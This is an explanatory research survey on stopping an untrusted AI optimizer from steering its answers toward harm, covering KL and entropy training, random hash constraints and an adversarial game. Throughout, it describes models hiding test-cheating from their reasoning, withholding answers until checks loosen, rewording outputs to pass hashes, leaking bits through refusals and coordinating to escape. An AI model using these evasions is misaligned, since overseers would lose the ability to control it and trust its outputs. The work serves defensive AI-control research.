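Accounts conflict on whether leading developers use a KL penalty. In June 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of AISI wrote in *Preliminary investigation* that most leading open pipelines, including those of DeepSeek and Kimi, have a KL penalty or an equivalent penalty on each token. RLHF Book's *Q&A 3* notes that the Kimi K3 report never mentions KL in its training objective, and says that quietly omitting it is the default among leading developers. Companies that keep their methods secret may or may not use such a penalty.

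Even where developers keep the penalty, the reference seldom imitates people faithfully. It is often the model after training on example answers. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* describes extensive training on curated reasoning as common among open-weight models. Lambert's solution preserves whatever biases such a reference has in its free choices.

An ordinary penalty also does not reliably stop a model from exploiting a flawed score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B against an automated judge with penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. Exploitation of the judge's flaws, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar at every weight.

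Golechha and colleagues found a side effect of KL penalties that could make steering harder to notice. They trained models on programming problems so hard that the models initially solved fewer than 2% of them. They told the models about three ways to cheat the tests and asked them not to cheat, but the models learned to do so anyway. Without a KL penalty, Olmo-3-32B usually described the cheating in its written reasoning. In all three repetitions of the experiment, adding the penalty made it cheat more often without mentioning it.

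A likely explanation is that the cheats were too simple to need any reasoning. Writing about them earned no extra reward but moved the reasoning away from the reference, so the penalty discouraged mentioning them while the reward kept them in the code. When the researchers applied the penalty only to the code, reasoning and behaviour mismatched about half as often.

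## Rewarding variety in the answers

A KL penalty preserves the reference distribution's relative probabilities among equally rewarded answers. A uniform reference gives every possible answer the same probability, so it favours none of them. Penalising divergence from it is equivalent to rewarding the model for entropy. In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving considered whether existing training methods that reward entropy could solve their problem.

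### Sampling answers by their reward

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds the entropy of the model's choices to its reward. For a single answer y to a request x, training maximises

E[R(x, y)] + α H(π),

where H(π) is the entropy of the model's answers in nats, and α sets how much it counts. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, used this objective to train simulated robots, hoping they would learn all the ways of performing a task instead of only the best one. Applied to whole answers, their formula for the optimum is

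π(y) ∝ exp(R(x, y)/α).

Answers with equal rewards therefore get equal probabilities.

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) aim to produce each output with a probability proportional to the reward itself. Researchers have used them to design molecules, which a model assembles piece by piece and can often reach by several routes. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, train them with a condition that must hold for every route s₀ → s₁ → … → sₙ from an empty start to a finished object x:

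Z × P_F(s₁ | s₀) × … × P_F(sₙ | sₙ₋₁) = R(x) × P_B(s₀ | s₁) × … × P_B(sₙ₋₁ | sₙ).

P_F is the model's probability for each next step. P_B works backwards and gives a probability for each partial object that could have come just before. Z is the total reward of all possible objects. If we add up both sides over all the routes to x, the left side becomes Z times the probability of producing x, and the right side becomes R(x), because the backward probabilities add up to 1. So a model that meets the condition produces x with probability R(x)/Z. Training minimises the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides, and it learns an estimate of Z along with the model because Z isn't known in advance.

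A language model writes text from left to right, so there is only one route to each answer. The condition then simplifies to Z × π(y) = R(y), and training a GFlowNet is equivalent to maximum-entropy learning with ln R as the reward and α = 1.

### What the exact optimum would achieve

In the login example, both methods would write each of the 1,048,576 passing programs equally often, so the entropy among those programs would be 20 bits. A hidden objective that counts weak options would score no higher than if coin flips chose the options.

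At the optimum, the model also can't send hidden messages in its programs. To encode some bits z in a program, the model must have access to them, for instance in its instructions. But the optimal distribution over programs is the same whatever z is, so the program contains no information about z. Encrypting the message doesn't help, because training calculates entropy from the model's own probabilities, and a model that is copying out a message puts nearly all its probability on one option at each choice.

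*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that under a KL penalty, a model's shortfall from the optimum equals the penalty's weight, α, times the model's KL divergence from the optimum. An entropy bonus is the case with a uniform reference. The steering model that flips a coin for each of the 17 harmless choices and always takes the three weak options is 2.08 nats from the optimum, so with α = 0.01 it loses 0.021 on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

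A careful model that always takes the three sound options loses the same amount. Training for entropy would therefore push it away from writing only clean programs and raise its rate of harm to the base rate of seven in eight.

A commenter on the post expected exact reward-proportional sampling to give good outputs in all but a small fraction of cases. The rates of insecure code found in evaluations of current models are evidence against this. Sampling uniformly from all programs that pass their tests could be even worse, because these would include programs that no sensible engineer would write.

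### Why training may not reach it

The first obstacle Pfau and Irving describe is that finding the optimum will probably be intractable in most cases. Haarnoja and colleagues say that sampling from their optimal policy is also intractable, and they train a second network to approximate it. For text, the difficulty begins with the first word, because its correct probability depends on the rewards of all the ways the answer could continue, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length.

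A learned estimate can substitute for that knowledge, but small errors in it accumulate. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which a model writes strings of the letters a, b and c, and the target is a uniform choice among all strings without a c. Suppose the estimate is 10% too high for any partial string that ends in a. The model then picks the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In a string of 400 letters, the expected excess of a's is about one standard deviation, and in a string of 10,000 it is nearly five. A slight bias towards weak options could build up in the same way across a long program. Rohatgi and colleagues prevent the build-up for a broad class of errors with a sampler that sometimes erases what it has written and tries again.

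A developer might also wrongly think that training had succeeded. The steering model writes each of its 131,072 programs with probability 1/131,072. If its estimate of Z is also 131,072, then Z × π(y) = 1 = R(y) for every program it writes, and the training loss on those programs is zero. The true Z is eight times as large, but only a program with a sound option would reveal this, and the model never writes one.

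For this reason, the guarantee that Whitammer and colleagues prove requires training on samples that can include every possible output. They usually sample from a more random version of the model, which would help here only if that version sometimes took the sound options. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, put a number on the requirement. For trajectory balance, their bound on the KL divergence between model and target, added up in both directions, is at most

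2 × √(2CL).

L is half the average squared error in the balance condition, measured in logarithms. C grows when training rarely samples the outputs on which the model and target disagree. With L = 0.0001, the bound is 0.03 nats when C = 1 and 0.89 nats when C = 1,000. If training never samples those outputs, C is infinite and the bound gives no information.

The second obstacle is that, away from the optimum, entropy can rise without any gain in safety. The steering model above keeps 17 of the 20 bits, or 85% of the maximum entropy, while every program it writes is insecure. It can also bring the total back to 20 by randomly naming three variables, each with two possible names. In a program of several hundred lines, names, comments and spacing could supply far more entropy than the security choices do, so a developer who watched the total would hardly notice three missing bits.

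### How ordinary training loses variety

Most work on variety in language models aims instead to make repeated attempts more useful. Developers often let a model try a problem many times, and extra attempts help only if they differ. According to *The Choice of Divergence* (2026), reinforcement learning often improves a model's accuracy on a single attempt but lowers its chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts.

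*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) traces the loss of variety to the training objective. With a KL penalty, differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. If the penalty's weight is 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies an answer's odds against a lower-scoring one by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, compared with the reference model. An entropy bonus with that weight has the same effect. In the login example, an extra reward of 0.01 for speed would be enough to make almost every answer compare secret codes in the leaky way.

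Equally rewarded answers also keep the same relative odds as in the reference model, however small the KL penalty is, so the rarer ones stay rarer. GX-Chen and colleagues correct this by raising the reward for good answers that are rare under the reference model, so that all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. They report more variety without a loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

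For steering, the effect of this correction depends on the reference. If the reference makes weak options more likely at every choice, the correction gives sound ones extra reward. But a developer who trusts the reference should not want this kind of variety. Suppose the reference is the careful engineer who takes the sound option nine times in ten. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the correction would add 0.01 × ln 9, or about 0.022, to the reward for each weak option, and at the optimum the share of clean programs would fall from 72.9% to 12.5%.

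In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) blame the loss of variety on maximising average reward. An answer that the model already writes often also receives larger updates, so its lead over equally good answers grows. They argue that entropy bonuses oppose this pressure but cannot remove it. That claim is too strong for the optimum, where an entropy bonus makes equally rewarded answers equally likely. But training can stop well short of the optimum. In their experiment on a grid with four equally good regions, a standard method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) settled mostly on one region despite an entropy bonus.

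### Remedies, and whether they would notice steering

Researchers have proposed several ways to restore variety, which differ in what they count as a different answer. The steering model from the login example is a useful test for each.

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adapts trajectory balance to language models that reason at length. Its 32-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38.3% for GRPO. An AI judge rated its solutions to competition problems nearly twice as diverse as those of the best alternative. However, the original loss made training unstable on answers of up to 8,000 tokens, so *FlowRL* divides the log-probabilities by the length of the answer, which changes the distribution the model is trained to match.

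FlowRL does not aim for a uniform distribution in any case. Before the adjustment for length, its target is proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp(15 R(x, y)),

where π_ref is the starting model. This is the optimum of an ordinary KL penalty with a weight of 1/15. Some such reference is hard to avoid for text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^9,398 different texts of 2,000 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. A correct answer's advantage of e¹⁵, about 3.3 million to one over any single wrong text, would not make up for their number. But the reference also brings back its own habits, so if the starting model always takes the three weak options, so does FlowRL's optimum.

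Sinha and colleagues instead divide each answer's reward by how often it appears in a group of samples for the same request. They tested this on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles in which several hypotheses fit the evidence and researchers can list them all. The table shows the percentage of these hypotheses that each trained model found.

| Training method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean rules |
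|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| FlowRL | 12.8 | 26.9 | 10.7 |
| GRPO with rewards divided by frequency | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

FlowRL did no better than GRPO overall on HypoSpace, although FlowRL's designers had found its outputs more diverse. Their AI judge rated different routes to the one correct answer of a competition problem, whereas HypoSpace counts different answers, which is closer to what matters for steering.

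The correction depends on answers repeating. Sixteen samples from the steering model would all be different programs more than 99.9% of the time. Each would then have a frequency of one in sixteen, so every reward would grow by the same factor and training would continue as before. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that frequencies are hard to estimate when there are many possible outcomes.

Other methods score several answers together. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Ibn Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that draws sets of four attempts and multiplies their average reward by a measure of how much they differ. All four attempts receive the same training signal, so an unsuccessful attempt can still be rewarded for being unusual. In a simulated world of rooms and locked doors, two attempts counted as different if they visited different sets of rooms.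 On tasks that required fetching an object, the method succeeded 63.2% of the time, against 33.4% for the standard algorithm it modifies and 39.8% for the better of the two plain baselines. On another set of tasks, it barely beat that baseline, by 47.0% to 45.4%.

With login services, the variety score would depend on how difference is measured. The steering model would get the highest score if any change in the text counted. If only the three security choices counted, its four programs would be identical and the set would score zero, as would a set of four programs from the careful model.

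Vector Policy Optimization, from Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, splits the reward into components, such as one for each test a program must pass. The model writes three answers in a row. Training then draws random weights for the components, scores the set by its best answer under those weights, and averages over many draws, so a set scores well if its answers have different strengths. On questions that require combining several passages, the best of 30 answers scored 0.832 on average after this training, compared with 0.728 after GRPO. On mazes, the scores were 0.593 after this training and 0.432 after GRPO, but the model had scored 0.714 before either.

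This method does not protect against steering, because it treats two answers as identical when they score the same on every component, as all login services that pass the tests do. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues criticise entropy for ignoring the quality of answers, but their measure cannot detect differences in choices that don't affect the scores.

All these methods were designed to improve performance, and none of these studies tests a model with a hidden objective. UK AISI lists testing GFlowNets, maximum-entropy learning and KL penalties for unexploitable search as an open question, and it knew of no earlier work on it.

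### Counting meanings instead of tokens

Ibn Hamid and colleagues observe that entropy bonuses often produce variation in individual tokens without producing different strategies. The alternative is to sort outputs into groups by meaning and reward variety across the groups. If g(y) is the group that output y belongs to, the total entropy splits exactly into two parts:

H(y) = H(g(y)) + H(y | g(y)).

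The first part is variety in meaning, and the second is variety among outputs that mean the same thing. If outputs are grouped by the eight possible settings of the three security choices, a model that flips a coin for every choice has 3 + 17 bits. The steering model has 0 + 17, which makes its lack of variety in the security choices obvious.

Grouping also corrects a bias that uniform sampling over texts would leave, which favors options that can be expressed in more ways. Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO with an entropy bonus ended up going to the first almost every time, while dividing each reward by how often its destination was reached kept the two about equally common. If a program could express a weak option in 35 ways and the sound one in 7, choosing uniformly among texts would select the weak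 option 83% of the time, compared with half the time when choosing uniformly among meanings.

The hard part is choosing the groups. If developers know that the three security choices matter, they can test for them and don't need to randomise. Otherwise, they might ask an AI judge which programs differ in substance, but the judge may miss the differences that a capable model would exploit.

In a useful middle case, people can see a difference without knowing which side of it is dangerous. For example, a reader can easily tell which of two databases a research plan uses. If training made the two equally common, a model that had always chosen the unsafe one would choose it only half the time, even though nobody had identified the risk. The model could still hide a message in the wording, because variety in meaning doesn't limit how it uses the second part of the entropy. Pfau and Irving's game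 is an attempt to focus on differences that matter without listing them in advance.

One of the post's authors proposed a test for the game that would also suit entropy methods. Researchers would first train a model to imitate code with vulnerabilities, then apply the method and see whether the rate of vulnerabilities returned to normal. The author would be fairly confident in a method that did this in a number of training steps proportional to the number of bad examples. Researchers testing an entropy bonus would need to measure vulnerabilities separately from entropy, because the model could raise its entropy by varying names while its code stayed just as insecure.

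## Adding random constraints to the answer

Entropy methods work only if training gets close to its optimum, and limits on selection or divergence work only with a trusted source of outputs. A random constraint on the finished answer needs neither. Once the task is fixed, the developers draw a random hash function, which turns any text into a short string of bits, and they accept only answers whose hash is all zeros. Which answers pass is random, so the particular harmful answer that a misaligned model would otherwise have given will probably fail. The developers have to draw the hash function last, because anyone who knew it in advance could prepare harmful answers that pass.

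### Halving the choice with each bit

One simple kind of hash uses XOR constraints. Suppose we write the 20 free choices in the login service as 20 bits. To make one constraint, the developers flip a coin for each bit to decide whether to include it, then flip once more to decide whether the included bits must have an even or odd sum. *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026) explains that each constraint keeps roughly half the solutions. Ten constraints would leave about 1,024 of the 1,048,576 passing programs, and 20 would leave about one.

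Any two different programs differ in at least one bit, and a constraint includes that bit half the time. Knowing that one program passes therefore doesn't help predict whether the other does, and both pass all k constraints with probability 1/4^k. The proofs below require only this property, called pairwise independence.

### Unique solutions and uniform sampling

Computer scientists developed the technique to study satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values for a formula's variables that make the whole formula true. No known algorithm solves every such problem efficiently. Some formulas have no solution, and others have exponentially many. In *NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions* (1986), Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved that finding the solution of a formula that has only one is just as hard, provided that algorithms may use random numbers, so the variation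 in the number of solutions does not cause the difficulty.

Their proof needs a way to turn a formula with many solutions into a formula with one. The main idea, as University of Waterloo's *Lecture 14* explains, is that if a formula has about 2^k solutions, a random hash to k bits should leave about one of them. Nobody knows k beforehand, so the method makes a separate formula for each possible value.

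Pairwise independence implies that the chance of exactly one solution surviving is at least μ − μ², where μ is the expected number of survivors and μ² allows for a second solution surviving. For some k, μ lies between 1/4 and 1/2, so the chance is at least 3/16. Picking k at random lowers this chance to the order of 1/n for a formula with n variables. Dell, Kabanets and colleagues proved in *Is Valiant–Vazirani's Isolation Probability Improvable?* that no efficient method can raise it above 2/3 for all formulas unless small circuits can solve every satisfiability problem, which most complexity theorists doubt.

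Developers therefore can't count on a constraint to leave exactly one answer. Knowing the number of solutions helps but doesn't guarantee it. If a fully random hash has as many possible values as there are solutions, requiring a particular value leaves no solutions about 37% of the time, exactly one 37% of the time and two or more 26% of the time.

Researchers who want random solutions get around this by aiming for a small group of solutions. Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank proved in 2000 that a perfect satisfiability solver is enough to sample solutions uniformly. According to *Row-Private Symmetric Cone Programming* (2026), their algorithm sometimes reports failure, but when it succeeds, every solution is equally likely. The result was theoretical, and *Constrained Sampling and Counting* (Meel, Vardi and colleagues, 2015) reports that such algorithms could not handle even a few dozen variables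 in practice.

The practical version that Meel and colleagues describe, UniGen, has three steps:

1. Estimate the number of solutions.
2. Add enough XOR constraints to leave only a small group.
3. List everything in the group and pick one solution at random.

UniGen guarantees that the probability of drawing each solution is within a chosen factor of the uniform probability, and it handled formulas with about half a million variables. On a problem with about 16,000 solutions, the researchers drew four million samples from UniGen and four million from a perfectly uniform sampler, and could not statistically distinguish the two sets.

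Guaranteeing uniform samples still takes a lot of computation. Chip designers use such samplers to generate random test inputs, and *SAT Sampling at Scale via GPU-based Boolean Constraint Propagation* (Nadel, Shalmon and Strichman, 2026) describes a practical line of work that gives up the guarantee and checks the samples with statistical tests instead. The paper's sampler runs thousands of random attempts at once on a graphics processor and discards those that reach a contradiction. It was 83 to 1,571 times as fast as a leading conventional sampler, depending on the benchmark, and passed the same statistical test.

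A satisfiability solver has no hidden objective, and it can prove that it has listed every solution in the group. A language model that lists login services gives no proof that its list is complete. It could leave out the secure ones, and the developers would then pick at random from weak programs.

### A constraint for an untrusted model

In *How to safely use an optimizer*, published in March 2024, Simon Fischer adapted the idea to an untrusted system, a hypothetical "Oracle". This powerful optimiser returns high-scoring answers but may choose among them for its own purposes. Fischer drew on blockchains, whose users show that they have done a certain amount of computing by finding data with an unusual hash.

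Let S be the number of acceptable answers, B the number of those that are dangerous, and m the number of possible hash values (2^k for a k-bit hash). The developers draw a pairwise independent hash function, so each answer hashes to zero with probability 1/m. They tell the Oracle which function they drew and accept an answer only if it scores well and hashes to zero. Checking an answer takes one run of the scoring program and one hash.

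The proof that dangerous answers rarely survive takes one line. The chance that at least one of them hashes to zero is no more than the sum of their separate chances:

P(a dangerous answer survives) ≤ 1/m + 1/m + … + 1/m = B/m.

The developers also need at least one acceptable answer to survive. Let N be the number that do. Its average is S/m. Each answer adds (1/m)(1 − 1/m) to the variance of N, and because the answers are pairwise independent, these contributions simply add up, so the total variance is less than S/m. If no answer survives, N is S/m below its average. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of a deviation of at least t is no more than the variance divided by t², so

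P(no acceptable answer survives) ≤ (S/m)/(S/m)² = m/S.

Both chances are small if m is much larger than B and much smaller than S. Suppose a task has a trillion acceptable answers (S = 10^12), of which a thousand are dangerous (B = 10^3), and the developers choose ten million hash values (m = 10^7). The chance that any dangerous answer survives is then at most 1 in 10,000, and the chance that no acceptable answer survives is at most 1 in 100,000. The table shows that the developers don't need to choose m precisely.

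| Hash values (m) | A dangerous answer survives, at most | No acceptable answer survives, at most | Acceptable answers left, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^5 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | 10 million |
| 10^7 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 10^9 | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10^11 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 | 10 |

The bound on dangerous answers holds however capable the Oracle is, even if it writes every candidate itself, because it can't return an answer that doesn't exist. The risk still adds up over many requests. With m = 10^7 and a new hash each time, the chance that a dangerous answer survives at least once in a thousand requests could be as high as 10%.

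The constraint also limits how much information the Oracle can hide in its choice of answer. It could send about 40 bits by choosing among a trillion answers, but only about 17 if the constraint leaves 100,000. As m approaches S, the hash leaves about one random answer, so the method approximates a quantilizer that treats all acceptable answers as equally likely.

Fischer assumes that B is much smaller than S, and argues that dangerous answers are rare because an answer is dangerous only if something chose it to serve a different goal. Fischer limits this argument to modest tasks. For a request to make 10^30 paperclips, most successful plans would be dangerous whoever chose them. A commenter doubted that dangerous answers are rare for any task important enough to change the course of AI development, because such tasks usually involve technology that could itself be used to take over the world.

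### The cost of passing the hash

A random constraint makes the task harder. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026) tests how thoroughly AI agents search by using hash constraints, which are easy to check but give a language model nothing to optimise, so an agent has to try possibilities one by one. If that is the only way to pass, an agent would need to produce about ten million otherwise acceptable answers to find one that satisfies a hash with ten million possible values. At a cent per answer, that would cost $100,000.

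*How to safely use an optimizer* suggests that a smaller m may be enough for an Oracle of limited ability. A few dangerous answers would survive, but might be too hard for the Oracle to find. This assumes that as m grows, dangerous answers become harder to find at least as fast as acceptable ones do. Fischer had not examined that assumption in detail, and described the whole method as a last resort for a kind of system that people should preferably never build.

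In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving describe how developers could use the hash without knowing S. They would lengthen it one bit at a time until the model's reward dropped, which would show roughly how many ways there are to earn a top score. They would have to repeat this for each request, because the number varies. Pfau and Irving reject the approach because the hash would need to be thousands of bits long, since a model could vary the spacing, comments and variable names across hundreds of lines of code. A choice between two comments in just 300 places would give 2^300 versions, or about 2 × 10^90. Trial and error can't find the one that passes, and Pfau and Irving say that no efficient algorithm can carry out the strategy with such long hashes.

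Independent choices are an exception, because XOR constraints are linear equations and a computer can solve thousands of them quickly. Suppose a program has 3,020 two-way choices, none of which affects the tests or limits the others. A model given 3,020 equations could solve them directly, and the solution would settle the three security choices as arbitrarily as coin flips would.

The number of equations must be almost exactly right, though. If the developers used 3,007 equations, 13 too few, the model could steer as freely as before, even though the error is less than half a percent. It could take the weak option on all three security choices and then solve the equations for the other 3,017 choices. With ten more unknowns than equations, it would find a solution more than 99.9% of the time.

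Choices in real programs are not independent either. Using one library rules out options elsewhere, and a test suite is not a set of linear equations. The model would have to satisfy the tests and the XOR constraints together. This combination is slow even for satisfiability solvers, and Meel and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the length of the constraints, each of which typically involves half of all the variables.

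### Rewording a harmful answer

A short hash is practical, but a model can get around it. UK AISI's list of research questions points out that if developers hash a solution's text, the model only has to vary the wording until its chosen solution passes. Suppose a model has written a login service with all three weaknesses and must pass a 20-bit hash. Two dozen comments that can each be written in two ways give 16.8 million versions of the same program, and about 16 of them will pass. The model doesn't need to rerun the tests, because comments don't affect them, and an ordinary computer can calculate the hashes in seconds.

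Fischer's proof still holds when answers can be reworded, but its bound becomes weaker. If every answer in the earlier example has a million wordings, there are 10^18 acceptable texts and 10^9 dangerous ones. With m = 10^7, about 100 dangerous texts survive on average, and the bound B/m guarantees nothing. The developers could restore the original protection by raising m to 10^13, but they would have to count the wordings to choose this value, and the model would have to search a million times as long. A long program has so many wordings that the hash again needs thousands of bits.

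The hash therefore has to act on meaning, and UK AISI says it is important to isolate the key elements to restrict. This can be done precisely for formulas, because in many problems a small set of variables determines all the others, and hashing that set alone is enough. Hashing only these variables made the samplers that Meel and colleagues describe 100 to 1,000 times as fast without weakening their guarantees. Finding the right variables by hand had proved error-prone, so the researchers wrote an algorithm to do it.

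That algorithm needs a formula, so it cannot be applied directly to a research plan. Developers could ask a second AI system to summarise each answer as a list of its main decisions and then hash the list. But a steering model could rephrase the same harmful plan until the second system produced a summary that passed. The summary must also include the decision that matters. If it leaves out whether password-reset links expire, for example, the hash does not restrict that choice.

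Developers who can list every important decision hardly need a hash, because they could flip a coin for each one and tell the model the results. This would work as well as a hash for independent decisions and require no search. A hash would be more useful when the decisions limit one another, since a random combination might be impossible to build.

A commenter under Fischer's post suggested random rules in plain language. For example, one part of a compiler might have to declare each variable as late as possible and use only three registers, while another might have to declare all its variables at the top and use every register. A model can follow such rules without trial and error, and it can't satisfy them by rewording comments. The rules could disrupt a backdoor that depends on one exact arrangement of the code. However, each rule removes only a little freedom, and none of them would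 affect whether a login service's reset links expire.

### Answers that a model withholds

When an Oracle returns nothing, the developers have to decide whether the task is impossible under the constraint. *How to safely use an optimizer* warns that lowering m and trying again could be very dangerous, because a deceptive Oracle could withhold its answers until the constraint is loose enough for a dangerous one to pass. In the example with a trillion answers, if the Oracle waited until m fell to 1,000, one dangerous answer would pass on average, and with a fully random hash there would be a 63% chance that at least one passed.

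If the developers knew S, the first refusal would be a strong warning. With S at a trillion and m = 10^7, at most one draw in 100,000 leaves no acceptable answer, so a refusal would almost certainly mean that the Oracle was too weak to find one or was withholding it. But the developers can only estimate S, which Fischer suggests doing by studying similar, easier problems with known solutions. If S were only a million, the same hash would leave no acceptable answer about 90% of the time, and an honest refusal would be normal.

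Pfau and Irving's method for finding the right hash length is vulnerable to the same trick, because it treats a drop in reward as a sign that no solutions remain. In the example with 3,020 choices, a steering model that pretended to fail once the hash exceeded 3,007 bits would keep enough freedom to take all three weak options. UK AISI lists finding restrictions that resist withholding as an open research problem.

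In reply, Fischer proposes comparing several Oracles, or modifying an Oracle according to how it performs. If one Oracle finds an answer that another claimed not to have, the developers have caught the second one withholding and can retrain or scrap it. In a footnote, Fischer concedes that this would fail if every Oracle above a certain level of ability used the same deceptive strategy. They might do so without communicating if each used the same natural feature of a problem to decide when to stay silent.

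Another commenter asked whether newly trained Oracles might cooperate with the scrapped ones in a long-term plan to escape and reward them all. Fischer thought this would take nearly perfect coordination. Each Oracle would have to predict, for every kind of question, whether people could find the answer some other way, since any mistake would expose it. This is a good reason to expect some withholding to fail when the Oracles differ. The argument is weaker for copies of one model or models with similar training, which are likely to judge each problem the same way.

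A refusal can also carry information. The same commenter observed that an Oracle sends one bit per request by answering or staying silent, and wondered whether a kilobyte would be enough to take over the world. Sending a kilobyte this way would require about 8,000 requests. Fischer agreed that the danger was real, and thought the Oracle could leak more than a kilobyte if people asked too many questions or loosened the constraint too far. Developers should at least deliver every result after the same fixed delay, so that the Oracle can't also send information through timing.

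For mathematical proofs, a third commenter proposed starting with an enormous m and lowering it gradually. The first proof to appear would be one of only a few that passed, leaving the Oracle a couple of bits of choice. Fischer objected that a deceptive Oracle could wait, and the commenter replied that people should stop using an Oracle that withholds proofs. That advice is sensible if people can detect the withholding, but this procedure should produce a long run of empty results at first even if the Oracle withholds nothing.

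Fischer also thought that developers could estimate how large B is by lowering m step by step. They would deliberately ask for dangerous answers, discard them, and note the value of m at which the first one appeared. But an Oracle that hid its dangerous answers would make B look smaller than it is, and the developers would then choose too small an m.

### Harms that are common among good answers

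The earlier objection that insecure plans far outnumber secure ones came from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who commented on Fischer's post. In Gwern's main example, people ask an Oracle dozens of times for a plan to cure cancer. They read each plan closely, inspect the Oracle's internal workings, and find no trace of a plot. They carry out one of the plans, and the next day they learn that strangers have downloaded the Oracle. None of the plans included setting a password on the databases. Gwern called this a sin of omission. A check for harmful content would miss it because the plans contain none.

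In the notation of Fischer's proof, B would be nearly as large as S, so any m large enough to exclude the dangerous answers would also exclude almost all the acceptable ones. A hash might reduce the Oracle's influence over which plan people get, but the plan would probably still leave the databases open.

A little steering makes this worse, as in Gwern's example of two databases. An Oracle that could make one binary choice unnoticed would pick the unsafe database every time and give truthful reasons, such as that database's flexibility.

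A hash restricts that choice only if it leaves very few plans. In the example with m = 10^7, it leaves 100,000. If half of all acceptable plans use the unsafe database, it is practically certain that at least one of the remaining plans does too, and the Oracle can choose it.

Fischer accepted the distinction between omission and deliberate harm, but thought it extremely useful to eliminate deliberate harm, because developers would then face only mistakes and human attackers, not a superintelligent adversary. Developers could defend against the leak in Gwern's story by keeping the Oracle's computer off the internet and carrying out the plan on a different machine. Gwern replied that people had connected language models to the internet despite such advice, so a merely neutral Oracle would still be dangerous. Fischer agreed that the method does not address that problem.

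The two were partly discussing different threats. A hash on meaning could stop a rare, elaborate backdoor but not an unset password. The developers could add a password test to the score, so that plans that fail it would no longer count as acceptable. But they can only add tests for weaknesses they think of, and in experiments many programs that pass their functional tests have security flaws.

In the login service, seven in eight passing programs have at least one of the three weaknesses. Suppose the developers apply a fully random 20-bit hash to the 20 choices themselves, so that rewording doesn't help. On average, about one of the 1,048,576 programs survives. If exactly one does, it has a weakness with probability 7/8, whoever wrote it. If several survive, a steering model can choose among them. When at least one program survives, the model could return a weak program 92% of the time and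 one with all three weaknesses 19% of the time. Without the hash, it could return one with all three weaknesses 100% of the time.

The model could make every program it delivers weak by refusing whenever only clean programs survive the constraints. This would raise its refusal rate only from 37% to 42%. Even if the developers knew the honest refusal rate exactly, they would need about 770 requests to detect the difference 80% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate, the standard used earlier for biased choices. If the model delivered only programs with all three weaknesses, it would refuse 88% of requests, which the developers would soon notice.

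The hash restricts a careful model just as much. Such a model would otherwise write a clean program every time, but with the hash, a clean program would be available for only 19% of the requests that had any surviving program.

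## A game that makes one model randomize against another

A hash restricts answers without evaluating them, so developers must decide beforehand which features it should act on. Pfau and Irving wanted a second model to look for those features during training. In *Unexploitable search*, they developed a suggestion by the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple into a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Alice, the model that answers the request, tends to lose if Bob, the second model, can predict how she will use her free choices.

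### How the game works

Both players see the same request, and a round has four steps:

1. Bob chooses a classifier, a rule that labels each possible answer "evil" or not, and keeps it secret from Alice.
2. Alice writes an answer.
3. If the classifier does not label her answer evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob tries to write an answer with a similar score that the classifier does not label evil. He wins if he succeeds, and Alice wins if he fails.

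Bob can label any feature "evil", even a variable name, and nobody checks whether the feature is harmful. The last step stops him from flagging a feature that every good answer needs. For example, if he flags all login services that check passwords, he can't write a passing service that avoids the flag, so he loses.

Suppose Alice always writes services whose password-reset links never expire. Bob can flag such services, write one with expiring links and win every round. Training then pushes Alice to make the links expire at least some of the time. Bob only has to detect that Alice always uses permanent links, so this works even if he can't tell that they are dangerous. In the discussion under the post, Pfau similarly said that a classifier can work by forcing Alice to vary her answers, even when it is hard to explain to a human why an answer is harmful.

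The published rules let Alice win with an answer that fails every test, as long as Bob's classifier doesn't flag it. Developers would therefore also have to keep training her on the visible reward. The examples below assume she gives only top-scoring answers.

### Four equally good answers

Suppose a request has exactly four top-scoring answers, A, B, C and D. Bob does best with classifiers that flag three of them and leave one unflagged. If he flagged all four, he would have no answer left to write himself, and if he left two unflagged, Alice would have more ways to win.

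When both players choose uniformly at random, Alice wins one round in four. A player who uses any other strategy lets the opponent win more often. If Alice gives the four answers with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, Bob can always spare the last one and win 90% of rounds. If Bob spares A more than a quarter of the time, Alice can always answer A and win more than a quarter of rounds. Uniform play is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

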